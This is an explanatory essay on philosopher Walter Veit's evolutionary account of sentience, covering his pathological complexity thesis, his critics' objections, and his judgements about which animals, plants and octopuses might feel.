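# Walter Veit on the evolution of sentience and whether AI could be sentient

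## Who is Walter Veit, and what does he want to explain?

Walter Veit is a philosopher of biology and mind at the University of Reading in England. He studies the evolution of consciousness, including when subjective experience first appeared, how it helped the animals that had it, and which species have it now. His main proposal, the pathological complexity thesis, is that consciousness helps an animal handle the trade-offs in its life, such as whether to feed or hide from predators. He thinks the earliest form of experience was feeling good or bad, and that other forms, such as conscious sight and self-awareness, came later. Most of his writing is about animals, but he has also asked whether AI systems could be sentient or have welfare.

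### Career and influences

Veit completed his first degree, in philosophy and economics, at the University of Bayreuth in 2018 and a master's degree at Bristol in 2019. He then wrote his doctoral thesis, *Health, Agency, and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2022), at the University of Sydney. Veit's *Curriculum vitae* (2023) dates the degree itself to 2023. In January and February 2022 he was a visiting student at the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy, part of Ludwig Maximilian University. He became an external member that April, which he lists as a courtesy appointment, and started a postdoctoral job at Bristol in September. He has been a lecturer at Reading since 2023, according to his profile on The Conversation, and the University of Reading still lists him in that post.

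Two of the main influences on Veit's work were his supervisors in Sydney. Paul Griffiths, the primary supervisor, ran the project on the philosophy of medicine that paid for the doctorate, and the word "pathological" in Veit's thesis reflects that background. It refers to health, meaning how well an organism carries out the way of life that best serves its reproduction. Peter Godfrey-Smith, the second supervisor, had argued in a 1996 book that the function of cognition is to help an organism deal with a complex environment. Veit gave his own thesis about consciousness the same form, and he credits Godfrey-Smith's work with inspiring him to write on animal consciousness.

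In *Pathological Complexity and the Function of Consciousness in Nature* (2025), his introduction to a journal issue about his book, Veit names two more: Daniel Dennett and Donald Griffin. Dennett, a philosopher who commented on parts of the doctoral thesis, pressed the question of what consciousness does for the creature that has it, which he called the "hard question." Griffin helped discover echolocation in bats and later founded cognitive ethology, the study of animal minds in the surroundings where they evolved. He hoped that biologists would one day write the "final, crowning chapter of the Darwinian revolution" by bringing animal experience into their science. Veit adopted this aim and used the phrase as a chapter title.

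Veit's most frequent co-author is Heather Browning, a philosopher at the University of Southampton who specialises in animal sentience and welfare. The publication list on his website, *Research*, has more than fifty pieces they wrote together, including a 2024 book on zoos. Much of his work on measuring animal feelings comes from this collaboration.

### Consciousness, sentience and valence

People use "consciousness" for several things, including being awake and being able to report one's thoughts. Veit means phenomenal consciousness, which is having subjective experience. A creature is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that creature, a phrase Thomas Nagel made famous in a 1974 essay on what it is like to be a bat. In the opening pages of his thesis, Veit contrasts humans with bush fires, plants, robots and bacteria, which seem to have no subjective experience,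 though he notes that most people take this for granted.

Sentience is narrower than consciousness. It is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, or, as Veit puts it in *Précis of A Philosophy for the Science of Animal Consciousness* (2025), the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. A creature could conceivably see colours and hear sounds without any of it feeling good or bad, but Veit doubts that consciousness began that way in evolution. He also calls sentience "minimal consciousness", because he takes it to be the simple form from which richer forms evolved. Valence is the positive or negative quality of a state, and Veit calls it hedonic valence when an animal feels it.

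The qualification "when an animal feels it" is needed because a body can register harm and respond to it without feeling anything. A person with a complete spinal cord injury at chest height feels nothing in her legs, yet a pinprick to the sole of her foot may still make the leg pull away. Nerve endings in the skin send a signal to the lower spinal cord, which sends one back to the muscles without involving the brain. An uninjured person's leg also pulls away, but she feels pain as well, and Veit wants to know what that feeling adds.

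Many philosophers would first ask how nerve signals, however complicated, could give rise to any feeling. Joseph Levine called this the explanatory gap, and David Chalmers called it the hard problem of consciousness. Veit does not claim to have solved it. He thinks it will seem less difficult once we know what experience is for and how it evolved in small steps, but this is more a hope about where the research will lead than an argument.

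Keith Frankish, a philosopher on Veit's own side, criticises his vocabulary in *Closing the Cartesian bureau de change* (2025). He urges Veit to commit to a thoroughly functionalist account, on which a mental state is defined by what it does. He objects particularly to the word "qualia", which philosophers designed for private feels that no description of functions could capture. Veit answered in *On the Evolution, Science, and Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2025) that scientists revise the meaning of words all the time. "Life", for example, once implied a vital spark, and biologists kept the word after they stopped believing in the spark. This is a reasonable defence of the word, but it doesn't answer Frankish's other complaint, that Veit sometimes writes as if the feel of a state, over and above its function, moved the animal to act.

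### Starting from humans or starting from the beginning

Most scientists of consciousness begin by studying people. In binocular rivalry experiments, for example, researchers show a different picture to each of a volunteer's eyes. The volunteer usually sees one picture and then the other, although the light reaching the eyes stays the same. By comparing brain activity with the volunteer's reports, researchers try to separate conscious from unconscious processing. They then build a theory, for instance that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and ask whether an octopus or a computer meets the theory's conditions. Christian de Weerd calls this the top-down experimental approach in *As Above, so Below?* (2025).

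A more cautious version does without a finished theory. Researchers look for abilities that accompany conscious experience in people, such as learning to link two events separated by a pause. They then test for these abilities in other species and revise the list as results come in. Veit counts this as top-down too, because it still starts from the human case.

He complains that both tend to mistake what is special to humans for what is basic to experience. For example, people can easily assume that consciousness must be unified, because an adult human who looks inward seems to find sights, sounds and feelings together in a single stream. Integrated information theory, one of the best-known theories in the field, treats unity as a defining feature of consciousness. But surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of some patients' brains, and these patients still have experiences,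 though perhaps less unified ones. In fish and reptiles, the two halves of the brain naturally have only limited connections. If experience started out loosely organised, then a theory centred on unity describes a late refinement and wrongly implies that animals without it have no experience.

Veit compares the study of consciousness with immunology. Studying only the human immune system may produce an excellent theory of that system, but not a theory of immune systems in general. For a general theory, biologists compare many species and ask what the system does, how it varies and how it arose. Veit's bottom-up approach does the same for consciousness. He begins with the simplest experience that could have been useful to an animal, asks what way of life would have made its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and then adds more elaborate forms one at a time. He also holds that experience varies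 by degree and along many dimensions, both between species and within one, rather than being either on or off like a light. He calls this variation "phenomenological complexity".

De Weerd accepts a good deal of this, including the point that the field has paid too little attention to evolution. He objects that fossils and facts about ancient ways of life may show that animals came to face harder choices, but not whether those animals felt anything as they chose. The experiments on people at least provide a way to tell conscious from unconscious processing. In *How to Live in the Moment* (2025), De Weerd and Dung extend the criticism to every approach that judges theories of consciousness mainly in evolutionary terms, using Veit's account as their example.

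Veit replies that his critics have attacked a straw man. Nobody who studies the evolution of the eye ignores what is known about human eyes, and a bottom-up researcher can likewise use any experiment from the top-down tradition. He adds that evidence from humans is a less reliable guide to species more distantly related to us.

The first part of the reply seems right, and it makes the dispute smaller than either side suggests. The second part also applies to Veit's own work. If tests developed on people are shaky when applied to a snail, they are just as shaky when Veit borrows them, and he has no replacement that can separate felt from unfelt processing in a snail. He concedes that the science of consciousness so far lacks tests that could force a change of direction. For now, evolutionary reasoning can make some accounts of the use of experience more plausible than others. It can also,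 perhaps more reliably, stop researchers from treating human experience as the standard.

### The 2023 book and its critics

Veit set out his programme in *A Philosophy for the Science of Animal Consciousness*, a short book based on his doctoral thesis. Routledge published it in June 2023 with a foreword by Nicola Clayton, whose Cambridge laboratory he had visited for five months as a student. His summary in *The role of consciousness in adaptive behaviour* (2025) describes six chapters, each building on the one before. In the first he argues that the study of consciousness needs a Darwinian footing and introduces the pathological complexity thesis. The second is a long review of how experience varies along five dimensions, which he adapts from Jonathan Birch and colleagues: sensory experience, evaluative experience (feeling good or bad), the experience of a self, the experience of time,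 and the unity of experience at a given moment. In the third he asks which of these came first and concludes that evaluative experience did. In the fourth, the central chapter, he places its origin in the Cambrian explosion, around 540 million years ago, when animals with many new kinds of body appeared. In the fifth he turns to living animals, from slugs and insects to octopuses, fish, reptiles and crows. In the sixth he sums up and looks ahead to animal welfare and, briefly, to AI.

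The book has received an unusual amount of attention for a first monograph. *Adaptive Behavior* gave it a two-part special issue with nine commentaries, and *Philosophia* also devoted an issue to it. In the second part of *Pathological Complexity and the Function of Consciousness in Nature* (2025), Veit sorts the nine commentaries into five critiques and four applications of his framework to particular organisms, including elephants, macaques and the piping plover, a shorebird. He helped bring the commentators together and was the handling editor for Frankish's piece, so the number of commentaries is a poor measure of how widely the field has taken up his ideas. Several of the commentaries are nonetheless sharply critical.

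Among the separate reviews, Nadine Meertens's *Hedonic valence at the core of consciousness* (2024) is favourable. She calls the book "a promising initial step" towards Griffin's vision. She likes Veit's criticism of human-centred research and his decision to put pleasure and pain at the core of consciousness, an old idea that the field has largely neglected. She mainly doubts his claim to have narrowed the explanatory gap. She argues that he offers a reason why feeling evolved, which is different from explaining how a physical process could be felt. Even someone who had explained how evaluation comes to be felt might still have to explain how experience becomes unified, and so on for each further dimension, which would leave five small gaps in place of one large one. Meertens allows that this could be progress, because researchers could then work on the gaps one by one. I think her distinction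 holds in any branch of biology. For example, the advantages of flight explain why natural selection favoured wings, but not how wings produce lift.

Maja Kittel, in *We don't need a Science of Animal Consciousness* (2024), goes further and argues that Veit may have undermined the science he wants to found. The first of her two arguments is that the book is more speculative than it looks. For example, Veit rules out a basic sense of self as the first form of experience because he thinks it would be too much to grant corals and sponges a self-concept. Kittel agrees about the self-concept, but points out that a bare point of view on the world need not involve any concepts. She finds his treatment of insects similarly loose. Godfrey-Smith had suggested that insects might have sensory experience without feeling good or bad. Veit disputes the evidence, and adds that even if Godfrey-Smith were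 right, insects might once have had such feelings and later lost them. Kittel objects that if Veit can explain the evidence this way, hardly any finding could count against his theory. She attributes the problem to a circularity rather than to carelessness, since researchers need clear concepts to collect good evidence about the simplest minds, but need such evidence to clarify the concepts.

Kittel's second argument starts from Veit's comparison of consciousness with movement, a general word for many different things. She writes that flying, swimming and crawling have so little in common that there is no real science of animal movement in general, only studies of particular kinds. If experience varies as much as Veit believes, researchers may end up with many sciences of different consciousnesses, and may learn little about humans from studying snails. That would be hard to reconcile with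 his Darwinian belief in continuity. Kittel does not regard this as a disaster, and she praises the framework for loosening assumptions people carry over from humans.

The first argument is the stronger of the two. Biologists have learned a good deal by comparing flying, swimming and running, for instance by the energy an animal uses to move a kilogram of its body a given distance. The comparison works because they can measure energy in both fish and birds. A general science of consciousness would also need a quantity that can be measured across species, and Veit proposes pathological complexity.

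## Why does Veit think feeling evolved?

Veit thinks feeling good or bad evolved because it gave early animals a quick way to choose what to do. An animal that can swim, grasp and hide has to choose one of these at any moment, and to choose well it must weigh needs as different as hunger and safety. He thinks feeling let animals compare all these needs on one scale. In *Complexity and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2022), his main article on the subject, Veit argues that consciousness has the function of helping an animal respond to what he calls pathological complexity.

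Veit uses "function" to mean the reason conscious animals left more offspring than their rivals. He doesn't mean that experience has only one use today. In *The Role of Consciousness in Adaptive Behavior*, the preprint of his book summary, Veit (2024) thinks it naive to expect one function to cover every kind of experience.

### Pathological complexity

Veit defines pathological complexity as the "computational complexity of the Darwinian, or 'economic,' trade-off problem" that every organism faces in trying to maximise its fitness over its life. That is, it is how hard it would be to work out the best way for an organism to live.

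The measure covers both the body and its surroundings. Godfrey-Smith's thesis about cognition emphasized the complexity of the environment. Fred Keijzer, another philosopher, emphasized the body, and argued that nervous systems first evolved to make many cells move as one animal. Veit thinks each view leaves out part of the problem. For instance, if the seasons become harsh and erratic, a lineage may do best by becoming simpler and breeding fast when times are good. The organism then has less to work out, even though its environment is more complex.

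In a reply to critics, *Defending the Pathological Complexity Thesis* (2023), Veit lists other factors that can raise pathological complexity, such as a longer life, more life stages and the presence of predators. The most important factor for the origin of feeling is the range of actions open to the animal. Bacteria and oak trees face trade-offs too, so pathological complexity alone does not make an organism conscious. Veit claims that feeling became worth having when this complexity rose steeply, a rise he dates to the Cambrian.

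Veit introduced pathological complexity in *Consciousness, complexity, and evolution* (2022) as an evolutionary replacement for the "biologically neutral" kind of complexity in integrated information theory. Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg, who have a rival theory of how consciousness began, objected that the name makes the complexity itself sound like a disease. Veit replied that health and choice both depend on trade-offs. A biologist can compare a broken bone with an infection only by how much each reduces the animal's fitness, and an animal choosing between food and safety needs a similar common measure. He admits that "life-history complexity" might have been less confusing.

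### A forager's choice

To make the idea precise, Veit turns to state-based life-history theory, a branch of mathematical biology. Its models describe an animal by its state, such as its energy reserves, and work out which action would leave it the most offspring on average from that point on. The basic equation is:

V(x, t) = max over a of [ B(x, a) + Σ P(x′ | x, a) · V(x′, t + 1) ]

Here x is the animal's present state, t is the day and a is an action. B is the number of offspring the action produces immediately. P is the chance that the action takes the animal from x to x′ by the next day, and the sum runs over every state it might end up in. V, the value of a state, is the number of offspring the animal can expect if it always takes the best action. Biologists solve the equation by working backwards from the last day.

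The following example is not Veit's. A fish has energy reserves of 0 to 9 units and starves at 0. At the end of the season it leaves two offspring if it has at least 5 units, and none otherwise. Each day until then, it feeds in one of two patches. In the safe patch, its reserves stay the same. In the risky patch, it gains two units, but each visit carries a one-in-five chance that a predator kills it.

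With one day to go, a fish on 6 units should play safe, since it can expect two offspring that way and only 1.6 (four-fifths of two) from the risky patch. A fish on 4 units should take the risk, because it can expect 1.6 offspring that way and none by playing safe. With two days to go, even a fish on 2 units should take the risk. A good day brings it only to 4, which isn't enough to breed, but a fish on 4 with one day left can expect 1.6 offspring, so this fish can expect four-fifths of that, or 1.28. Whether the risky patch is the better choice therefore depends on the fish's reserves and the time left.

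This fish has ten possible states. If injury also matters and has ten levels, there are 100 combinations. A third variable with ten levels, such as the chance of finding a mate, makes 1,000, and six variables would make a million. The calculation has to cover every combination on every day. Marc Mangel and Colin Clark, two biologists who developed such models, warned in 1986 that these problems become infeasible to compute as variables are added. Veit infers that a calculation too hard for biologists is also too hard for the animal.

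Extra actions matter less in this example, because a third patch would give the fish only one more option in each state. But the number of possible actions also multiplies if an animal has to combine the movements of several body parts. Six limbs with five positions each allow 15,625 postures. David Spurrett, a philosopher who studies the evolution of preferences, pointed out that Veit had conflated the ways a body can vary with the things an animal can do with it, and Veit accepted the correction.

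Jablonka and Ginsburg complained that Veit's article contained no worked model. He answered that biologists do such calculations routinely, and that he was developing measures with life-history researchers at Oxford. He suggests counting the parameters and constraints in the model. This can only be a rough guide, since a constraint may make a problem easier by ruling out options.

### From trade-offs to a felt currency

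The calculation for the fish works because it turns hunger and predators into the same unit, expected offspring, which biologists call a common currency. No animal can know its expected offspring before deciding where to feed, but many organisms don't need to. A plant can grow roots, open leaves and make toxins all at once, by rules that natural selection has built in. An animal that moves as a whole can't swim left and right at the same time, so each thing it does means giving up others, and the best choice changes with its state. Veit argues that such animals must solve for themselves a problem that natural selection solves for most organisms, and that they needed a rough internal substitute for fitness.

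Veit thinks the substitute is pleasure and pain, an idea he credits mainly to the neuroscientist Michel Cabanac. The animal does whatever feels best, or least bad. Veit calls the first animals of this kind "Benthamite creatures", after Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian philosopher who held that pleasure and pain govern what we do. He says a simple ranking of options would not be enough, because a ranking that puts drinking above sleeping doesn't settle how much sleep a drink is worth. To settle that, an animal needs to register how good or bad each option is, with a neutral point between good and bad.

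I find the argument persuasive for animals that weigh many things flexibly, but weaker for choice in general. In a jellyfish, as Jablonka and Ginsburg suggest, the strongest signal may simply determine what the animal does. Consistent choices also don't prove that the brain has a currency, because an observer can describe any consistent chooser as if it were maximising some quantity. Veit relies on neuroeconomics, the study of how brains assign value, for evidence that the quantity is real. He quotes Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover on the need for a single dimension of value, but notes that they do not argue that it must be conscious.

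Spurrett's main challenge starts from this gap. An animal could rank its options unconsciously, or learn by unconscious reinforcement, in which rewarded actions become more likely. Even if a feeling does settle the choice, most of the work lies in reducing a mass of information to that one feeling, and this happens unconsciously. Veit agrees, and grants that evolution could have found an unconscious solution to the whole problem. He maintains only that feeling was an efficient solution and probably an easier one to evolve than a mental ranking of preferences. As support, he points out that robots coped badly with choices that simple animals make easily. But this shows only that the choices are hard, which Spurrett never denied, and not that feeling makes them easier.

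### Why evaluation first?

The usefulness of feeling doesn't show that it was the first kind of experience, so Veit argues for this by ruling out the other four of his five dimensions. Better eyesight helps an animal whether or not it sees consciously, so the benefits of vision don't explain why seeing should feel like anything. He doubts that a sense of self could have evolved gradually, or that it would have helped the first conscious animals. Split-brain patients suggest that experience doesn't have to be fully unified, and he thinks experience of time is the least likely dimension to have been there at the start. He finds it easier to explain why the remaining dimension, evaluation, feels like something, because the function of a bad feeling is to make something matter to the animal.

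*How to Live in the Moment* challenges this at several points. De Weerd and Dung note that the paper from which Veit took his dimensions describes three grades of self-consciousness, the lowest of which is telling events inside the body from events outside it. A sense of self could therefore have evolved step by step. They also find it easy to think of a use for one. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey holds that animals with insight into their own minds can better predict what others will do. De Weerd and Dung don't endorse this story, but they ask why we should prefer Veit's. They think the split-brain evidence is the right kind, but it comes from experiments on living people and doesn't rely on evolutionary reasoning.

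Veit's argument against vision as the reason feeling evolved also applies to his own explanation. If an animal can use its eyes without conscious sight, perhaps it can also tell good from bad without feeling anything.

### Is feeling enough without learning?

Ginsburg and Jablonka agree with Veit that consciousness arose in the Cambrian and requires evaluation, but they don't think evaluation is enough. Their marker for consciousness is unlimited associative learning, an open-ended ability to learn new links between cues, actions and outcomes. They argue that an animal with this ability must combine capacities including attention, memory over time, a system of values and a way to distinguish itself from the world.

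Veit thinks this list describes a later stage, when experience was becoming more like ours. Ginsburg and Jablonka deny that they started from humans. They say they left language and thoughts about other minds off the list because they also drew on years of research into animal learning. Veit's better point is that they offer their kind of learning only as a positive marker. An animal that has it is conscious, but one that lacks it might be too. This leaves room for the simpler feelings he has in mind.

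They replied with the hard case of jellyfish and comb jellies, which have some kind of evaluative system but no centralised nervous system and, according to Ginsburg and Jablonka, no associative learning. Veit presumably doesn't regard these animals as sentient, so what do they lack? Veit answers that many evaluative processes are unconscious, and that only a common currency would "imply—or at least strongly indicate" sentience. Whether jellyfish have one is still unknown, but experiments on how they handle trade-offs could test it. This answer is consistent, but it rests entirely on the common currency, and implying sentience is a much stronger claim than indicating it.

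### What was the first feeling about?

In *Toward a solid philosophical foundation of animal consciousness research* (2024), the biologist Daichi Suzuki asks what the first conscious animals were evaluating if they had only good and bad feelings. He writes that an animal with feelings alone would be living in a "hedonic dream", while one that could only sense and move would be a reflex robot. Veit replies that an animal need not experience the things it evaluates. Nervous systems processed information from the senses long before anything was conscious. An early animal could have detected food without experiencing it and felt only an urge to carry on or to stop. People, too, sometimes feel uneasy without knowing what has disturbed them.

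Such a bare feeling could exist, but it might not have been much use. The philosopher Jeremy Pober, in *Non-Experiential Evaluation* (2025), points out that a feeling lasts only as long as it is felt. Suppose an animal felt discomfort yesterday and made a movement that brought it food. Unless its nervous system stored the link, the same discomfort today would only make it move aimlessly. Pober concludes that a system for storing the value of past outcomes must have come before feeling. Veit can accept that unconscious memory did this, but then much of the benefit he credits to feeling comes from a system that works without it.

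Suzuki proposes that consciousness predicts the immediate future by combining what an animal perceives with what it wants. Veit finds this too narrow, because the warmth of sunlight on the skin or the dull ache of an old injury is more than a forecast. He also finds it too broad, because immune systems and bacteria predict too, and few people think they are conscious. Suzuki avoids the second problem by requiring predictions that extend over time and involve evaluation. Veit answers that the explanation then depends on evaluation rather than prediction.

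Suzuki also doubts that consciousness is an adaptation and thinks it may be a by-product of how predictive brains are built. Veit objects that brains use a lot of energy, and that selection would have removed the machinery of consciousness if it brought no benefit. He adds that consciousness probably had a use if, as Suzuki believes, it evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods, and octopuses and their relatives. Neither point rules out a by-product. Selection preserves haemoglobin, which makes blood red, whether or not the colour is useful. If predictive brains produced feeling as a side effect, feeling would appear separately wherever such brains evolved.

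### Did the currency have to be felt?

De Weerd and Dung make the same objection to Veit's whole thesis. They grant, for the sake of argument, that Cambrian animals needed a common currency and that valence supplied it. But they say this reveals at most the function of valence, and leaves open what felt valence could do that unfelt valence could not. When Veit says that feeling became "worth having" as trade-offs multiplied, he already assumes that feeling helps with trade-offs, and he gives no evidence that it was the more efficient way to handle them. De Weerd and Dung accept that consciousness has a function and that experiments could reveal it, so their objection doesn't rely on the hard problem.

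Pober adds evidence that valence can work without being felt. Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julia Wilbarger showed volunteers happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. The volunteers reported no change in how they felt, but thirsty volunteers who had been shown happy faces poured themselves more of a fruit drink than a control group did, and those shown angry faces poured less. In a second experiment, volunteers took only a sip, and those who had been shown happy faces rated the drink more highly and put a higher price on it.

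Pober's other example is the brain's reward system, which compares the reward an animal expected with the one it got and adjusts its behaviour. In one experiment, volunteers worked for sums of money that they saw only subliminally. Larger sums still produced more activity in brain areas linked to motivation and a stronger response in the skin. Neuroeconomists describe reward as a common currency. Pober's source for this is a review by Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher, which Veit also cites to support his own view.

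From this Pober argues that unfelt valence would have come first, because it does the same job with fewer resources. This last step is doubtful, since nobody has measured how many resources a brain needs for feeling. The experiments with faces are also open to question, because people may have faint feelings they don't report, and the volunteers' brains already contained whatever conscious liking requires. But the results make it hard to assume that a common currency has to be felt.

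In December 2025, Veit wrote that he would deal with the problem in the journal *Philosophia*, where Pober had raised it, as had Bob Fischer and Meghan Barrett in a separate commentary. Almost a year later, that reply does not seem to have appeared. In the same December article, though, Veit begins to answer the problem when he responds to Frankish's question about what a feeling is. He says that a feeling and the brain's state of control are the same thing. If so, asking what feeling adds to the currency is like asking what heat adds to the motion of molecules. But he also thinks that many evaluations are unconscious, so he has to say which ones are identical with feelings. If they are the ones that serve as a common currency, the reward system looks like a counterexample.

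His latest public statement is a lecture at a workshop on animal consciousness and the brain. Veit (2026), in *My Lecture at St Hilda's College Oxford (27th October 2026)*, says it was about two kinds of consciousness that need explaining and how both might have evolved. Before this, he mostly tried to explain the first feelings and treated everything else as a later enrichment, so this is at least a change of emphasis. He does not mention unconscious valence in the description.

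Veit has a good case that animals with many options needed some way to compare them, but he still has not shown that they had to feel the comparison. Pober thinks Veit could show this by asking what an animal gains when the currency is conscious. De Weerd and Dung suggest it would help to find a brain mechanism that has a special role in trade-offs and behaves differently when people perceive something consciously than when they perceive it unconsciously.

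## Which animals does he count as sentient, and how could this be tested?

Veit treats vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) as sentient, leaves open whether insects and snails are, and rules out plants and single cells. Nobody can check these judgements directly, because nobody can observe another creature's experience. In *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness* (2020), Browning and Veit explain why indirect tests are unreliable. The paper predates Veit's own theory, but the problems it describes also apply to that theory.

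### The measurement problem

Scientists usually check a new test against cases where they already know the answer. For example, they try a blood test for a disease on people who have the disease and people who don't. Humans are clear cases of conscious beings, but researchers would already need a working test for consciousness to identify a being that certainly lacks it.

Most researchers therefore compare conscious with unconscious processing in people. In trace conditioning, for example, a volunteer hears a tone and, after a pause, feels a puff of air in one eye. Eventually she blinks at the tone alone. Volunteers don't learn the link if experimenters hide the first signal from awareness, for instance by flashing a picture and immediately covering it with another. So some researchers take an animal's ability to learn across such a pause as a sign that it is conscious.

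Browning and Veit object that the experiment compares two kinds of processing inside a being that is already conscious, whereas the question about a bee is whether it is conscious at all. People may need awareness to link the tone and the puff only because of how human brains work, and a brain built differently might not need it. The inference can also fail in the other direction. A driver sometimes gets home with no memory of the trip, which suggests that driving doesn't require consciousness, but she could not have learned to drive without it. Browning and Veit compare the mistake to looking for the marks of life by studying corpses. Corpses decay and living bodies don't, but a test based on that difference would wrongly count rocks as alive because they don't decay either.

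An indicator of sentience that worked perfectly in people might still not work in other species. Browning and Veit think shared anatomy and ancestry give some reason to expect it to work in other animals, though less reason the more distantly they are related to us. They are far more doubtful that it would work in machines, which share neither with us.

They still recommend testing for consciousness, using several lines of evidence that rest on different assumptions, so that a mistake in one is unlikely to spoil the others. If an animal shows trace conditioning, avoids harmful stimuli and has suitably complex neural circuits, they would infer that consciousness best explains all three. The principle is sound, but the example is weak by their own standards. The case for trace conditioning rests on the comparison they have just criticised, and they note in the same paper that bacteria also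 avoid a harmful stimulus when they move away from acid.

### Where Veit draws the lines

Veit thinks sentience first appeared at about the beginning of the Cambrian, though he doesn't think there was a first sentient animal. He places "semi-proto-quasi sentient creatures" between those that plainly felt something and those that plainly didn't, and compares the transition to the one from gliding to flight.

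The ancestors of vertebrates, molluscs and arthropods had probably separated before the Cambrian began. If feeling is no older than the Cambrian, a fish, an octopus and a bee (supposing bees feel anything) did not inherit it from a common ancestor, and it evolved more than once. Browning and Veit still warn against comparing these groups as if they were independent cases. Biologists once thought that animal eyes had evolved separately in different groups, and then found that the same gene, PAX6, is involved in their development. Veit also points out that some lineages may have lost feeling, just as snakes lost their legs, so ancestry alone can't settle whether a living species is sentient.

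Veit is confident that fish, reptiles, crows and octopuses are sentient. He calls insects and gastropods, the group that includes snails and slugs, boundary cases. In his book he had suggested that gastropods such as the sea slug *Aplysia* might have only evaluative experience. Suzuki, the biologist who defends a prediction-based theory, objected that a slug's ability to evaluate things doesn't show that it feels anything. Veit agreed that gastropods may not be conscious. He now says that before anyone confidently calls them conscious, researchers should show that they have high pathological complexity and that they make motivational trade-offs, which would indicate a common currency.

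In a motivational trade-off, an animal gives up some of one thing to get or avoid another. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel tested this in 2009 with hermit crabs, which live in empty snail shells and prefer some kinds to others. They gave some of the crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Only shocked crabs left their shells, and fewer left shells of a preferred kind. A simple withdrawal reflex would have driven crabs out of both kinds equally, so the crabs were weighing the shock against the value of the shell.

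This is good evidence that crabs weigh one need against another. It doesn't show that they feel the shock unless such weighing has to be felt, and the experiments with unnoticed faces and sums of money that Pober collected make it doubtful that it does. The test also can't confirm Veit's theory, because it counts as a test of sentience only if the theory is right.

The condition about pathological complexity is even harder to apply, because Veit sets no threshold for "high" complexity. Carolyn Ristau, who worked with Donald Griffin and studies the piping plover, shows how a researcher might begin. She lists the decisions a plover faces at each stage of its life, such as where to nest, when to fight a neighbour, and whether to feign a broken wing to draw a predator away from the eggs. In one of her field experiments, people in different clothes walked past nests, and some then approached a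 nest and stood over it. The birds later reacted more strongly to those people, even when everyone kept a safe distance. Veit (2025), in *Comparative Consciousness Research in Ecological Context*, counts this as evidence that plovers learn quickly who is dangerous.

Ristau doubts that such work will reveal when a species has no consciousness. Veit accepts that this is a serious problem, but hopes that comparing the life histories of Cambrian species with those of modern animals will help determine whether insects and gastropods are sentient. This comparison is limited because fossils record life histories less well than bodies.

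### Plants and single cells

Plants face trade-offs too, but Veit excludes them because of how they are organised. Each plant cell makes its own decisions in parallel with the others, influenced by their signals, much as employees do in a company. Few people think a company is conscious, even though they often describe it as wanting or deciding things. Since a plant's actions don't compete with one another as an animal's do, Veit sees no function for feeling in plants. He considers the probability of plant consciousness very low but not zero.

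He made this argument in reply to Özlem Yilmaz, who holds doctorates in plant biology and philosophy. Yilmaz agrees that plants don't have consciousness as most animals do, but suggests that they may have some version of their own. Veit answers that she offers no positive case for it. He grants that plants sense their surroundings and regulate themselves. He says much the same of bacteria, which perceive, evaluate and distinguish themselves from other things. He thinks people who infer from this that bacteria are sentient have confused cognition with consciousness.

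Veit's argument about plants depends on his account of what feeling is for. Someone who thinks, like Suzuki, that consciousness is a by-product of certain brains would need a different reason to exclude plants, such as their lack of neurons. Veit's account also raises a question about the octopus, whose arms make many of their own decisions. He concludes that octopuses' experience may be partly divided, not that they feel nothing, and he uses a scheme that others devised to describe such differences.

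### Five dimensions of experience

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, set out the five dimensions in a 2020 article with the biologists Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton. They proposed giving each species a profile that rates it on every dimension, instead of ranking all species on a single scale from less to more conscious. They also listed experiments for each dimension, and Veit (2023) reproduces the list in *The Explanandum*, a chapter of his book. To study unity, for example, a researcher trains an animal to respond to something it sees with one eye and then shows the same thing to the other eye. To study time, the researcher tests whether the animal can remember what happened, where and when.

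Researchers use the mirror test to look for a sense of self, marking an animal's body where it can see the mark only in a mirror. Masanori Kohda and colleagues tried it in 2019 with the cleaner wrasse, a small fish that eats parasites off larger fish. The wrasse tried to scrape off coloured marks but not transparent ones, and only when they had a mirror. Veit follows the primatologist Frans de Waal in treating self-awareness as a matter of degree, which makes the result less surprising. He adds that cleaner wrasse have an unusual reason to care about marks, because they feed by spotting blemishes on other fish. By the same reasoning, some species may fail the test because marks don't interest them.

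Veit changes the scheme in one important respect by giving profiles only to conscious creatures. Birch and his co-authors leave it unclear whether other creatures could have them. A single-celled *Paramecium*, for example, senses its surroundings, so in principle it could have a score for perceptual richness. In Veit's version, the profile describes what an animal's experience is like, but researchers must decide by other means whether it has any. Veit praises the scheme, but in *The Origins of Consciousness or the War of the Five Dimensions* (2022) he says that its tests derive from the study of human consciousness and should serve only as scaffolding.

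Veit's comparison of elephants and humans shows how much guesswork a profile still involves. He places elephants above humans for touch, smell and the experience of time, partly because old females seem to remember routes and water sources for decades. He places humans higher for vision and selfhood, and slightly higher for evaluation, because people also weigh things in money. But he admits that people may now use money for judgments they once made by feeling, which would make their evaluative experience poorer than that of elephants. Since the use of money could raise or lower the human score for evaluation, that score is a conjecture, and Veit calls the whole comparison speculative.

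### The octopus

Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms. A severed arm will still pull away from something harmful and make movements that look directed at a goal. Some philosophers have therefore wondered whether an octopus might contain nine subjects, one for the central brain and one for each arm. Suzuki thinks this unlikely, because nine selves would value things differently and get in each other's way. He points out that the central brain learns and makes decisions for the whole animal.

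Veit argues that a brain controlling every detail of eight flexible arms would be too slow, so it makes sense for an octopus's arms to handle many details themselves. He suggests that an octopus may switch between more and less unified experience depending on the task, and he rejects the choice between counting it as one subject or as nine. He sees something similar in split-brain patients, whose behaviour fits neither one stream of experience nor two.

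Suzuki replies that such patients still have an undivided brainstem, and that the systems for evaluation lie largely in these older parts of the brain. Veit concedes that the separation of the two streams may be overstated in vertebrates. He also thinks Suzuki's point supports his own view, because it suggests that evaluation is older than the rest of experience. This is partly fair, but the age of a brain region doesn't show when its activity first felt like anything.

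It is well established that an octopus's control of its body is divided, but not that its experience is. The reactions of a severed arm add little evidence for divided experience, because a person's leg can also pull away from a pinprick after a spinal injury, even though the person feels nothing. Veit's suggestion is most useful as a warning against assuming that an octopus must have a single point of view because people do.

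### Markers and precautions

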